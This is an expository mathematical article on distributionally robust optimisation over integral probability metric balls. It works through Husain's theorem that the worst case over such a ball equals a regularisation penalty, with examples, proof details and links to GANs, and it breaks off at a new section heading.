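# Distributionally robust optimisation with integral probability metrics, and its links to regularisation and generative adversarial networks

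## Distribution shift, worst-case training and distances between distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a model, or making another decision, when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data at hand, whereas DRO considers a set of distributions around those data and picks the model whose highest average loss across the set is lowest. The method developed in operations research, statistics and control theory. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it, partly because it offers an explanation of why regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty to the training objective, works as well as it does.

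Models do worse in use than in training for two reasons. A training set is finite, so its averages differ from those of the population it came from, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample (overfitting). The population can also change between training and use (distribution shift), for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a lender's customers get younger, or an attacker alters images slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases, the training distribution differs from the one the model is used on, which is not known exactly.

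### The min-max problem

Let $z$ stand for a data point (for a classifier, an image together with its label), $\theta$ for a model, and $h_\theta(z)$ for the loss of that model on that point. The expected loss $\mathbb{E}_Q h_\theta$ is the average of $h_\theta(z)$ when $z$ comes from the distribution $Q$. Training starts from a reference distribution $P$, usually the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training points. Ordinary training solves $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_P h_\theta$. DRO solves

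$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q h_\theta ,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$, the ambiguity set, contains every distribution against which the model should hold up. The formula works from the inside out. For each model, the supremum finds the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ that raises its expected loss the most, and the minimum then compares models by these worst values. Two models may have different worst distributions.

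In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the approach to the economist Herbert Scarf. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), Scarf worked out how much stock a seller should buy when they know only the mean and variance of future demand. His ambiguity set contained every demand distribution with that mean and variance. Sets of this type dominated the early research, but very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such a set still contains implausible distributions however much data is collected. In the 2010s, Ben-Tal and others turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, whose size the user can set and shrink as the sample grows.

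*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) gives a statistical reason to plan against the worst distribution. If the set of distributions considered contains the true population, the worst expected loss over the set is an upper bound on the loss in use, and nobody needs to know which member of the set is the true one. Kuhn and colleagues add a behavioural argument. In the Ellsberg paradox, many people prefer to bet on an urn whose mix of colours they know, even when the odds on the unknown urn may be equal or better, and a min-max rule captures that preference. But the rule is pessimistic. A large set guards against distributions that will never occur, and this protection raises the model's loss on ordinary data.

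### Balls of reweighted samples

Defining a neighbourhood of the reference distribution $P$ requires a distance $d$ between distributions. Most data-driven work uses the ball $\mathcal{U} = \{Q : d(Q,P) \le \varepsilon\}$, which contains all distributions within a radius $\varepsilon$ of $P$. The choice of $d$ determines which changes in the data count as small, how large the radius must be for the ball to include the true population distribution, and whether the worst case is computable.

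The f-divergences, one family of candidates, compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. For a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$, the divergence is $D_\varphi(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\,\varphi(dQ/dP)$ when $Q$ has no mass outside the support of $P$. The choice $\varphi(s) = (s-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$-divergence, and $\varphi(s) = s\log s - s + 1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) gives the ball around a sample of $N$ points explicitly, as the set of non-negative weights $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_N$ that sum to 1 and satisfy $\frac1N\sum_j \varphi(N\omega_j) \le \varepsilon$.

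Suppose that a training set has four points, that model A has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2 on them, and that model B has a loss of 0.6 on each. The average losses are 0.5 and 0.6, so ordinary training picks A. The weights in the $\chi^2$ ball of radius 0.12 that maximise A's expected loss are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which raise it to 0.8. Reweighting cannot change B's expected loss, so DRO picks B.

The worst case in this example moves weight towards the hard point but never creates a new point, which is the main weakness of these balls. If the population is continuous, as with images or measurements, it gives zero probability to the sampled points, so a ball of reweighted samples cannot contain it. This violates the first condition of Staib and Jegelka's upper bound. They describe this restriction to sampled points as a property of every f-divergence ball, as do Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026)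 in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*. Kuhn and colleagues, however, limit it to divergences whose $\varphi$ grows faster than linearly, such as Kullback–Leibler and $\chi^2$, which are infinite for any $Q$ with mass outside the sample. Total variation, also an f-divergence, allows mass elsewhere unless the user forbids it, as much of the literature does.

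Every f-divergence takes its largest possible value between a continuous population and a finite sample, because the two have no mass in common. For total variation that value is 1, so a ball around the sample contains the population only if it contains every distribution. The exception is a population with finitely many values, all of which appear in the sample.

### Integral probability metrics

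Integral probability metrics (IPMs) compare averages instead of ratios. Choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of real-valued functions on the data space, the test class, and define

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_Q f - \mathbb{E}_P f\big).$$

Two distributions are far apart if some test function has a much higher average under one than under the other. The overview in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) credits the name "integral probability metric" to Alfred Müller's 1997 paper. Zolotarev had earlier written about metrics with a ζ-structure. Müller's definition takes the absolute value of the difference between the averages. This doesn't change the distance if, for each function $f$ in the class of test functions, the class also contains $-f$ or $-f$ plus a constant, as it does in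 the standard examples below.

Every IPM gives distance zero between a distribution and itself, and with the absolute value it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It can also give distance zero between two different distributions if no function in the class separates them. Enlarging the test class never lowers the distance, so it never enlarges the ball of a given radius. Adding weighted averages of functions already in the class leaves the distance unchanged, because an average never has a bigger gap than the largest among the functions averaged. Adding copies of test functions shifted by a constant also leaves it unchanged, because the constant moves the averages under both distributions equally. Different test classes can therefore define the same metric.

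Total variation is the integral probability metric for functions with values between 0 and 1. The gap in averages is linear in $f$, so a function that equals 1 on some event and 0 off it attains the largest gap. The distance is therefore the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Many authors instead use functions with values between $-1$ and $1$, which doubles the distance. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in that convention is a ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ in the one used here, which may explain results that differ by a factor of 2 between papers.

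The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the integral probability metric given by the 1-Lipschitz functions, those whose value changes by at most $r$ between two points at distance $r$. It was originally defined in terms of transport. If $P$ and $Q$ are piles of sand of equal weight, $W_1$ is the least cost of turning one into the other, where the cost of moving a grain is its weight times the distance. Moving a unit of mass a distance $r$ changes the average of a 1-Lipschitz function by at most $r$, so the averages of such a function under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most the least transport cost. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem gives the harder result that the largest such difference equals this cost.

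Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores the similarity of two points, such as the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ with width $\sigma$. Sums of the functions $k(x,\cdot)$ and their limits form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For the Gaussian kernel, the norm on this space is large for functions that are tall or vary quickly. The test class is the unit ball, the functions of norm at most 1. Staib and Jegelka represent each distribution by its mean embedding, the average of $k(x,\cdot)$ over the distribution. The supremum over the test class, which is the MMD, equals the norm of the difference between the two embeddings and can be computed from averages of $k$ over pairs of points.

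A point mass is a distribution that puts all its probability on one point. We can see how the three metrics differ by measuring the distance from a point mass at 0 to one at 0.01, and then to one at 10.

| Metric | Test functions | 0 against 0.01 | 0 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | values between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $W_1$ | 1-Lipschitz | 0.01 | 10 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$ | unit ball of the kernel space | about 0.01 | about 1.41 |

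For total variation, the function that equals 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere completely separates the two point masses, however close they are. A 1-Lipschitz function can change by at most the distance between the masses, so $W_1$ equals that distance. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel grows roughly in proportion to the distance when the masses are close, as $W_1$ does, but levels off when they are far apart because the kernel is near zero for all distant points.

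The choice of distance determines which changes in the data a robust model is protected against. For example, a $W_1$ ball of radius 0.1 around the point mass at 0 contains the point mass at 0.01, and also the distribution that moves 1 per cent of the mass to 10. The total-variation ball of the same radius excludes the point mass at 0.01 but allows 10 per cent of the mass to move anywhere. Moving that mass to a million would give a $W_1$ distance of 100,000. Total variation therefore suits a dataset in which some fraction of the records may be arbitrarily wrong, a setting that Kuhn and colleagues connect with Huber's contamination model in robust statistics. $W_1$ suits small errors in every record, including the small changes to inputs that an attacker makes to mislead a classifier.

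The test class can also be far too large or far too small. If it contains all bounded functions, with no common limit on their size, every $Q$ other than $P$ is at infinite distance from $P$. This is because some event has a different probability under the two, and multiplying its indicator function by ever larger numbers makes the gap in averages arbitrarily large. The ball therefore contains only $P$, and DRO reduces to ordinary training. If the class contains only constants, all distances are zero, because a constant has the same average under every distribution. The ball then contains every distribution, and the worst expected loss is the loss on the worst data point, which is the older and more cautious problem of robust optimisation.

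Fang and colleagues use a test class between these extremes, made up of the loss functions of the candidate decisions. Their set contains the distributions that satisfy a limit on the second moment and under which no candidate's expected loss exceeds its average on the data by more than $\varepsilon$. They omit the absolute value because a distribution that lowers the loss does no harm. The usual test classes reflect only the geometry of the data space, so the balls they define may guard against changes that are irrelevant to the decision.

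### Regularisation and generative adversarial networks

Regularisation means adding a term to the training objective that penalises some models more than others. Training then minimises $\mathbb{E}_P h_\theta + \lambda R(\theta)$, where $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In ridge regression $R$ is the sum of the squared weights, so training keeps the weights small unless larger ones reduce the average loss by more than they add to the penalty term. The usual purpose is to stop a flexible model from fitting noise. A penalty can also measure how steeply the loss changes with the input, or how much it varies between data points. Penalties of this kind are the ones that matter for DRO, because worst-case training over an IPM ball equals ordinary training plus a penalty on the loss function. *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs* (Husain, 2020)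 extended this result from particular distances to IPMs in general.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial data, such as images. The critic, or discriminator, assigns a number to each image, and its training pushes that number up on real images and down on generated ones. The generator trains to close the gap. If $P$ is the distribution of the real data and $Q_G$ that of the output of a generator $G$, the game in its IPM form is

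$$\min_G \; \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \; \big(\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_{Q_G} f\big).$$

In practice, training alternates between some steps for the critic and one for the generator. The inner supremum is an IPM between real and generated data, so the critic is a test function. In the first GAN, the critic was a binary classifier with a cross-entropy loss, which corresponds to an f-divergence. Chen and colleagues list several later designs that use IPMs, including the Wasserstein GAN with 1-Lipschitz critics and the MMD GAN with critics from a kernel space. Both DRO and GANs optimise over a distribution, but DRO changes it to increase the loss, while a GAN changes it to reduce the distance between generated and real data.

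### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for these links varies in strength. A proof that worst-case training equals a certain penalty covers every model and radius that meet its assumptions, so any doubt concerns the assumptions. An approximation has an error that vanishes only as the radius shrinks. Staib and Jegelka object to most of the penalty results for Wasserstein balls for this reason, since a penalty that leaves out the higher-order terms is no longer a true upper bound on the worst case. A sampling bound gives a radius at which the ball contains the population distribution with, say, 95 per cent probability. The bound can be correct but far too cautious to use, and simulations with a known population can measure how cautious it is. Experiments on trained networks measure accuracy or image quality for particular architectures and datasets, usually where some assumption of the theorems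 fails. A penalty that helps in these experiments may do so for reasons unrelated to any ambiguity set. One paper can contain several of these kinds of evidence. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of Husain's paper rated the general theorem on DRO a solid improvement and the part on GANs "more tentative".

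## The exact theorem: a worst case over an IPM ball equals a penalty on the loss

Husain's general theorem on DRO gives the exact penalty for any IPM ball, at every radius. Most earlier theorems gave only an upper bound on the worst case.

### The gauge, the gap to the maximum and the penalty

The theorem assumes the data space $\Omega$ is a compact Polish space. Any closed and bounded region of Euclidean space qualifies, such as the set of images of a fixed size with pixel values between 0 and 1. The loss $h$ of a fixed model must be bounded and measurable (measurability is a technical condition needed for expected values to be defined). The test class $\mathcal{F}$ may be any set of bounded measurable functions. It need not be convex, or contain $-f$ for every $f$ it contains.

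Two quantities enter the penalty. The gauge of a function is its size relative to the test class:

$$\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h) = \inf\{\lambda > 0 : h \in \lambda\,\overline{\mathrm{co}}(\mathcal{F})\}.$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{co}}(\mathcal{F})$ is the closed convex hull, the set of weighted averages of test functions and uniform limits of such averages. The gauge of $h$ is the smallest factor by which the hull must be scaled to contain $h$, or infinity if no factor is large enough. For the 1-Lipschitz functions, the gauge of $h$ is its Lipschitz constant, because dividing $h$ by that constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function and dividing by anything smaller does not.

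The gap to the maximum is

$$J_P(h) = \sup_{\omega\in\Omega} h(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_P h ,$$

the rise in expected loss if all the probability could move to the worst data point. It depends on neither the test class nor the radius.

The robustness penalty splits the loss into two functions, measures one by its gap and the other by its gauge, and takes the cheapest split:

$$\Lambda_{\mathcal{F},\varepsilon}(h) = \inf_{h_1+h_2=h}\big(J_P(h_1) + \varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h_2)\big).$$

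This operation is called infimal convolution. The part $h_1$ is penalised as if there were no limit on the distance, so only its height matters. The penalty on $h_2$ is proportional to the radius and, if the test functions are 1-Lipschitz, to the Lipschitz constant of $h_2$.

Theorem 1 states that for every $\varepsilon>0$

$$\sup_{Q:\,d_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q h = \mathbb{E}_P h + \Lambda_{\mathcal{F},\varepsilon}(h).$$

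The equality holds for any fixed loss, including the loss $h_\theta$ of each candidate model, so the min-max problem becomes the regularised training problem $\min_\theta\,\{\mathbb{E}_P h_\theta + \Lambda_{\mathcal{F},\varepsilon}(h_\theta)\}$. Unlike the ridge penalty, which depends only on the model's weights, $\Lambda_{\mathcal{F},\varepsilon}$ depends on the loss as a function of the data and on $P$.

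The formula is also correct for the two extreme test classes. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all bounded functions, every gauge is 0, so the penalty is 0. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only constants, every non-constant function has an infinite gauge, so the penalty is $J_P(h)$.

### Every split gives an upper bound

One direction of the theorem takes two lines. For any $Q$ in the ball and any split $h=h_1+h_2$ with a finite gauge,

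$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_Q h - \mathbb{E}_P h &= (\mathbb{E}_Q h_1 - \mathbb{E}_P h_1) + (\mathbb{E}_Q h_2 - \mathbb{E}_P h_2)\\ &\le J_P(h_1) + \varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h_2).\end{aligned}$$

The bound on the $h_1$ term holds because the average of $h_1$ cannot exceed its maximum. For the other term, suppose that $h_2=\lambda f$ with $f$ in the closed convex hull. Replacing the function class with this hull leaves the distance unchanged, so the averages of $f$ under the two distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and those of $h_2$ by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. The gauge of $h_2$ is the smallest such $\lambda$.

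This argument doesn't use compactness, so every split of $h$ gives a valid bound on the worst case on any data space where the expected values exist. The two trivial splits, which put all of $h$ on one side, show that $\Lambda_{\mathcal{F},\varepsilon}(h)$ is at most the smaller of $J_P(h)$ and $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h)$.

### An example with three data points

Suppose the data space consists of the points 0, 1 and 4 on a line, with losses 0, 2 and 3, and the distance is $W_1$. The distribution $P$ puts all its mass at 0, so the expected loss under $P$ is 0 and the penalty equals the worst-case expected loss. The gauge of $h$ is 2, because the loss rises most steeply between the points 0 and 1, where it increases by 2 over a distance of 1. The gap between the expected loss under $P$ and the maximum loss is 3.

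A distribution $Q$ with mass $q_1$ at 1 and $q_4$ at 4 is at distance $q_1+4q_4$ from $P$ and has expected loss $2q_1+3q_4$. The worst $Q$ therefore solves

$$\max\; 2q_1+3q_4 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_1+4q_4\le\varepsilon,\quad q_1+q_4\le 1,\quad q_1,q_4\ge 0 .$$

Moving mass from 0 to 1 raises the expected loss by 2 per unit of distance, while moving it from 0 to 4 raises it by only 3/4. As the radius grows from 0, the worst $Q$ therefore moves mass only to 1, until all the mass is there at radius 1. Beyond that, the expected loss can rise only by moving mass from 1 to 4, which adds one unit of loss for three units of distance. At radius 4, all the mass is at 4, where the loss is highest, and the penalty stops growing.

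| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Worst $Q$: mass at 0, 1, 4 | Penalty | Optimal $h_2(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $1-\varepsilon,\;\varepsilon,\;0$ | $2\varepsilon$ | $h(x)$ |
| 1 to 4 | $0,\;(4-\varepsilon)/3,\;(\varepsilon-1)/3$ | $2+(\varepsilon-1)/3$ | $x/3$ |
| 4 and above | $0,\;0,\;1$ | $3$ | $0$ |

At $\varepsilon=2$ the worst $Q$ puts 2/3 of its mass at 1 and 1/3 at 4, which gives an expected loss of 7/3. The trivial splits give bounds of 4 and 3, both too high. Taking $h_2(x)=x/3$ leaves $h_1$ with values 0, 5/3 and 5/3. The gap of $h_1$ is 5/3, and $h_2$ adds $2\times\frac13$, so the bound is 7/3. This proves that 7/3 is the exact answer, since one distribution in the ball attains it and one split rules out anything higher. This split improves on the trivial ones because it puts the steep rise between 0 and 1 into $h_1$, where steepness adds no penalty, and only the gentle slope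 between 1 and 4 into $h_2$.

The slope of the penalty falls from 2 to 1/3 and then to 0 as the radius grows. For any loss or test class, the slope never rises with the radius, because $\Lambda$ is the lowest of a set of straight lines in $\varepsilon$, one for each split. Doubling the radius therefore at most doubles the penalty.

### Why the best split attains the worst case

The harder direction is proving that some sequence of splits always brings the bound down to the worst case, as the split above does. The *Supplementary Material for “Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs”* (Husain, 2020) gives the full proof.

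It begins by replacing the limit on the distance with a price. Let $\lambda\ge0$ be a Lagrange multiplier, a charge for each unit of distance beyond $\varepsilon$ and a credit for each unit short of it. Then

$$\sup_{Q:\,d_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q h = \sup_Q \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\big[\mathbb{E}_Q h + \lambda(\varepsilon - d_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P))\big],$$

where $Q$ on the right ranges over all distributions. If $Q$ lies outside the ball, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the bracket as negative as one likes, so such a $Q$ never attains the supremum. If $Q$ lies inside, the lowest value of the bracket is $\mathbb{E}_Q h$, at $\lambda=0$.

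The next step exchanges the supremum and the infimum, so that the choice of $\lambda$ comes first:

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \sup_Q\big[\mathbb{E}_Q h - \lambda\, d_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the three-point example at $\varepsilon=2$, the expression in braces is $2\lambda+\max(0,\,2-\lambda,\,3-4\lambda)$, because moving a unit of mass subtracts $\lambda$ times the distance moved. It equals 3 at $\lambda=0$, falls to its minimum of 7/3 at $\lambda=1/3$ and rises to 4 at $\lambda=2$. The values at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=2$ are those of the trivial splits, and the minimiser $\lambda=1/3$ is the Lipschitz constant of the optimal $h_2$.

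The inner supremum is a convex conjugate. The conjugate of a functional $G$ on measures is a functional on losses, $G^*(h)=\sup_\nu\,[\int h\,d\nu - G(\nu)]$, where $\nu$ ranges over all signed measures. Here $G$ is the sum of $\lambda\,d_{\mathcal{F}}(\cdot,P)$ and a term that is 0 for probability distributions and infinite for all other measures. The two conjugates are simple:

- The conjugate of the term that singles out probability distributions is $\sup g$, since the highest average of a function $g$ over all distributions is its supremum.
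- The conjugate of $\lambda\,d_{\mathcal{F}}(\cdot,P)$ is $\mathbb{E}_P g$ if $g$ lies in $\lambda\,\overline{\mathrm{co}}(\mathcal{F})$, and infinite otherwise.

Under a continuity condition, the conjugate of a sum is the infimal convolution of the conjugates. The inner supremum therefore equals

$$\inf_{h_1+h_2=h}\big\{\sup h_1 + \mathbb{E}_P h_2 \;:\; h_2\in\lambda\,\overline{\mathrm{co}}(\mathcal{F})\big\}.$$

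The rule requires one of the two functionals to be continuous at some point where the other is finite. Husain cites the rule as standard and does not check this condition, but it holds because $\sup g$ is finite for every bounded $g$ and changes by no more than the largest change in $g$. Kuhn and colleagues check the condition explicitly when they use the same rule to prove the duality theorem for transport costs.

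Because $\mathbb{E}_P h_2=\mathbb{E}_P h-\mathbb{E}_P h_1$, the sum $\sup h_1+\mathbb{E}_P h_2$ equals $\mathbb{E}_P h+J_P(h_1)$. For a given split, the smallest $\lambda$ for which the scaled hull contains $h_2$ is the gauge $\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h_2)$, so the term $\lambda\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h_2)$. Minimising over the splits gives the theorem.

### What compactness is for

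Exchanging a supremum and an infimum can change the answer. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, whoever chooses second can always win. Ky Fan's minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. If the maximising player chooses distributions, the set of distributions must be compact and the payoff must be upper semicontinuous, meaning that the payoff at a limit is never below the limit of the payoffs. The set of whole numbers is not compact because the numbers can grow without bound. A set of distributions on an unbounded line can also fail to be compact, because mass can move arbitrarily far along the line.

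Husain invokes compactness to exchange $Q$ and $\lambda$. (The proof describes the bracket as lower semicontinuous in $Q$, which appears to be a slip for upper.) That exchange would hold without compactness, because the problem is concave in $Q$ and $P$ lies strictly inside the ball. Compactness has more work to do in the rule for conjugates, which conceals another exchange. Writing the distance as a supremum over test functions turns the inner problem into

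$$\sup_Q\;\inf_{f\in\lambda\,\overline{\mathrm{co}}(\mathcal{F})}\big[\mathbb{E}_Q(h-f)+\mathbb{E}_P f\big],$$

and the infimal convolution is the same expression with $f$ chosen first.

The compactness argument depends on the type of probability used. Husain cites a lemma from Liu and Chaudhuri's *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs* (2018), which studies what a GAN learns when its critics come from a limited class. The lemma concerns finitely additive probabilities, which have to add up correctly only over finitely many disjoint events, whereas ordinary probabilities must also do so over infinite sequences of them. The set of finitely additive probabilities is compact by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, whether or not $\Omega$ is compact. Husain adopts this wider notion in the supplement but refers to ordinary probability measures in the main paper.

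The two notions can give different answers. Let $\Omega$ consist of 0 and the points $1, \frac12, \frac13,\dots$, with $P$ at 0. The loss is 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else. Each test function equals 1 on finitely many of the points $1/k$ and 0 elsewhere. The distance of an ordinary distribution from $P$ is its mass away from 0, so at radius 1/2 the worst expected loss is 1/2. But the penalty is 1. Every function in a stretched hull equals 0 at 0 and tends to 0 along $1,\frac12,\frac13,\dots$, so in any split with a finite gauge, $h_1$ is 0 at 0 and tends to 1 along the sequence. Its gap is therefore at least 1. Finitely additive probabilities explain the difference. One of them assigns probability 0 to each point $1/k$ but probability 1 to all of them together, so it is at distance 0 from $P$ and has expected loss 1.

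The theorem is thus correct for finitely additive probabilities, but needs further conditions for ordinary distributions. It is enough that $\Omega$ is compact, the test functions are continuous and the loss is upper semicontinuous. The loss in the example drops from 1 to 0 at the limit point, so it is not upper semicontinuous. Most training losses are continuous in the data, and therefore upper semicontinuous. A classifier's 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, is also upper semicontinuous if points on the decision boundary count as mistakes. The test functions for $W_1$ and for MMD with a Gaussian kernel are continuous. Some of those for total variation are not, but the continuous functions with values between 0 and 1 define the same distance, so the result still holds.

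Compactness also helps guarantee that a worst distribution exists. Kuhn and colleagues explain that some $Q$ attains the supremum if the ambiguity set is compact under weak convergence and the expected loss is upper semicontinuous in $Q$. On an unbounded space, there may be no worst distribution. Let $P$ be a point mass at 0 on the half-line $[0,\infty)$, with the loss $\sqrt{1+x^2}-1$ and a $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon > 0$. The loss is below $x$ for every $x>0$, so every distribution in the ball has an expected loss below $\varepsilon$. Moving a mass of $\varepsilon/R$ from 0 to $R$ gives an expected loss that approaches $\varepsilon$ as $R$ grows, so the supremum is $\varepsilon$ and no distribution attains it.

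### Simpler bounds on the penalty

The simplest split that is not trivial takes $h_1$ to be a constant $b$. A constant has no gap to its maximum, so $J_P(b)=0$. This yields Husain's Corollary 1:

$$\sup_{Q:\,d_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q h \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P h + \varepsilon\inf_{b\in\mathbb{R}}\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h-b).$$

Adding a constant to a loss changes its expected value by the same amount under every distribution, so it does not affect the exact penalty. It can affect the gauge, so the corollary subtracts the constant that minimises the gauge. Under $W_1$ the subtraction has no effect, because a shift does not change the Lipschitz constant. Under total variation with test functions between $-1$ and $1$, the gauge is the function's largest absolute value. Subtracting 1.5 from the three-point loss reduces its gauge from 3 to 1.5, and the bound from $3\varepsilon$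 to $1.5\varepsilon$. The new bound is exact up to $\varepsilon=2$, because a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in this convention allows a mass of $\varepsilon/2$ to move from loss 0 to loss 3.

Applying the corollary requires the gauge, and Lemma 1 supplies it for test classes of the form $\mathcal{F}=\{h:\zeta(h)\le1\}$. The measure of size $\zeta$ must be homogeneous, so that for some $k>0$, multiplying a function by $a>0$ multiplies $\zeta$ by $a^k$. The lemma gives

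$$\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h)\le \zeta(h)^{1/k},$$

with equality if $\zeta$ is convex. For the inequality, divide $h$ by $\zeta(h)^{1/k}$. The result has size 1 and therefore belongs to $\mathcal{F}$. Norms and Lipschitz constants have $k=1$, and mean squares have $k=2$. The lemma can also be read backwards: someone who already uses a penalty $\zeta(h)^{1/k}$ can find the test class, and with it the ball, against which the penalty protects.

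Equality also needs $\mathcal{F}$ to be closed, a condition missing from the lemma. For example, let $\zeta(h)$ be the mean squared gradient of the loss at $n$ training points. Flattening a smooth function in a tiny neighbourhood of each training point reduces $\zeta$ to 0 and can change the function's values by an arbitrarily small amount. The closed hull of $\mathcal{F}$ therefore contains every smooth function, so the gauge is 0 rather than the root mean squared gradient, and the corresponding ball contains only $P$.

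Lemma 2 describes how $\Lambda$ relates to its two trivial bounds. A functional $g$ is subadditive if $g(h+h')\le g(h)+g(h')$. Both $J_P$ and $\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}$ have this property, but the smaller of $J_P$ and $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}$ may lack it. Husain proves that $\Lambda_{\mathcal{F},\varepsilon}$ is the largest subadditive functional that never exceeds $\min(J_P,\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}})$. The main step is short. If $g$ is subadditive and never exceeds this minimum, then

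$$g(h)\le g(h_1)+g(h_2)\le J_P(h_1)+\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}(h_2)$$

for every split, so $g(h)\le\Lambda_{\mathcal{F},\varepsilon}(h)$.

In the three-point example at $\varepsilon=2$, the minimum is not subadditive. It is 3 for the whole loss $h$, 5/3 for the $h_1$ with values 0, 5/3 and 5/3, and 2/3 for $h_2(x)=x/3$. The values for the two parts add up to 7/3, so any subadditive functional that never exceeds the minimum is at most 7/3 at $h$. If the same one of the two bounds is the smaller for every function, the minimum is subadditive and equals $\Lambda$. The paper's Theorem 2, on the losses for which $\Lambda$ equals $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}$, connects this question to the training of GAN critics.

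Husain illustrates the gain over the Lipschitz penalty with the loss $h(t)=\sin 2t+t$ on the whole real line, a normal distribution $P$ with mean 0, and a $W_1$ ball of radius 1. The slope of the loss is $2\cos 2t+1$, which reaches 3, so the Lipschitz penalty is 3. The loss can also be split into $h_1(t)=\sin 2t$ and $h_2(t)=t$. The sine has a maximum of 1 and, by symmetry, a mean of 0, so its gap is 1. The Lipschitz constant of $h_2$ is also 1, so the bound is $1+1=2$.

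This example falls outside the theorem because the line is not compact and the loss is not bounded. The bound of 2 still holds, since the easy half of the proof needs neither assumption. Restricting the data space and the normal distribution to $[-10, 10]$ would bring the example within the theorem and leave both numbers unchanged. If $P$ were a point mass at 0, the bound of 2 would be exact. Moving all the mass to $\pi/4\approx0.785$ makes the sine equal to 1, and the remaining radius of about 0.215 is enough to move a small part of the mass a further $\pi$ to the next peak. The sine then contributes 1 to the expected loss, and the term $t$ contributes the full radius of 1.

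### The radius, the algorithm and the cost of computing the penalty

Theorem 1 turns a search over distributions into a search over functions, which is not necessarily easier. Finding the best split under $W_1$ is a small linear programme when there are three data points. For images, however, $h_1$ and $h_2$ range over an infinite-dimensional space, and evaluating $J_P(h_1)$ for a single split requires maximising a function over all possible images. If the loss comes from a neural network, that function can have many local maxima. Husain's paper contains no algorithm for this.

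The practical alternative is to train with an upper bound such as $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal{F}}$ in place of $\Lambda$. The true worst case is never higher than the bound implies, but training with the bound can select a different model. Suppose a second model has a loss of 2.5 at every point. Its worst expected loss is 2.5 at any radius, and its gauge under $W_1$ is 0. At $\varepsilon=2$, exact DRO selects the original three-point model, whose worst expected loss is 7/3. Training with the Lipschitz penalty selects the second model, because the original's penalised loss is 4. Whether the bound is exact can therefore affect which model is chosen, as well as how tight the guarantee is.

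The theorem also holds for every radius, so it can't be used to choose one. Whether a ball of radius 0.1 contains the population distribution depends on the sample size, the test class and the population, none of which the proof uses.

Fang and colleagues worked out these missing parts separately for their test class, which is made up of the candidate losses. Each candidate's loss therefore has a gauge of at most 1 and a penalty of at most $\varepsilon$. If every penalty were exactly $\varepsilon$, DRO would rank the candidates in the same order as ordinary training, so the robust choice can differ only if some candidates have a smaller penalty. To set the radius, they take a bound on the sampling error of the average loss for a single decision and extend it to all decisions at once. Their exact dual problem is infinite-dimensional, like the search for the best split, so they draw $M$ decisions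 at random and limit the expected loss only for those. Dropping the other limits enlarges the ambiguity set, which makes the approximation cautious. For piecewise affine losses, the approximation error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, and each sampled problem is a conic programme, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.

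## Lipschitz penalties from Wasserstein balls: when the equality is exact

For a $W_1$ ball, Husain's theorem implies that the worst expected loss exceeds the ordinary expected loss by at most the radius times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Earlier work on Wasserstein distances had shown that this bound is exact for many standard models, including support vector machines and logistic regression. Those proofs start from the transport definition of the distance, which makes the worst case much easier to calculate than it would be by searching for the best split of the loss.

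### The dual problem

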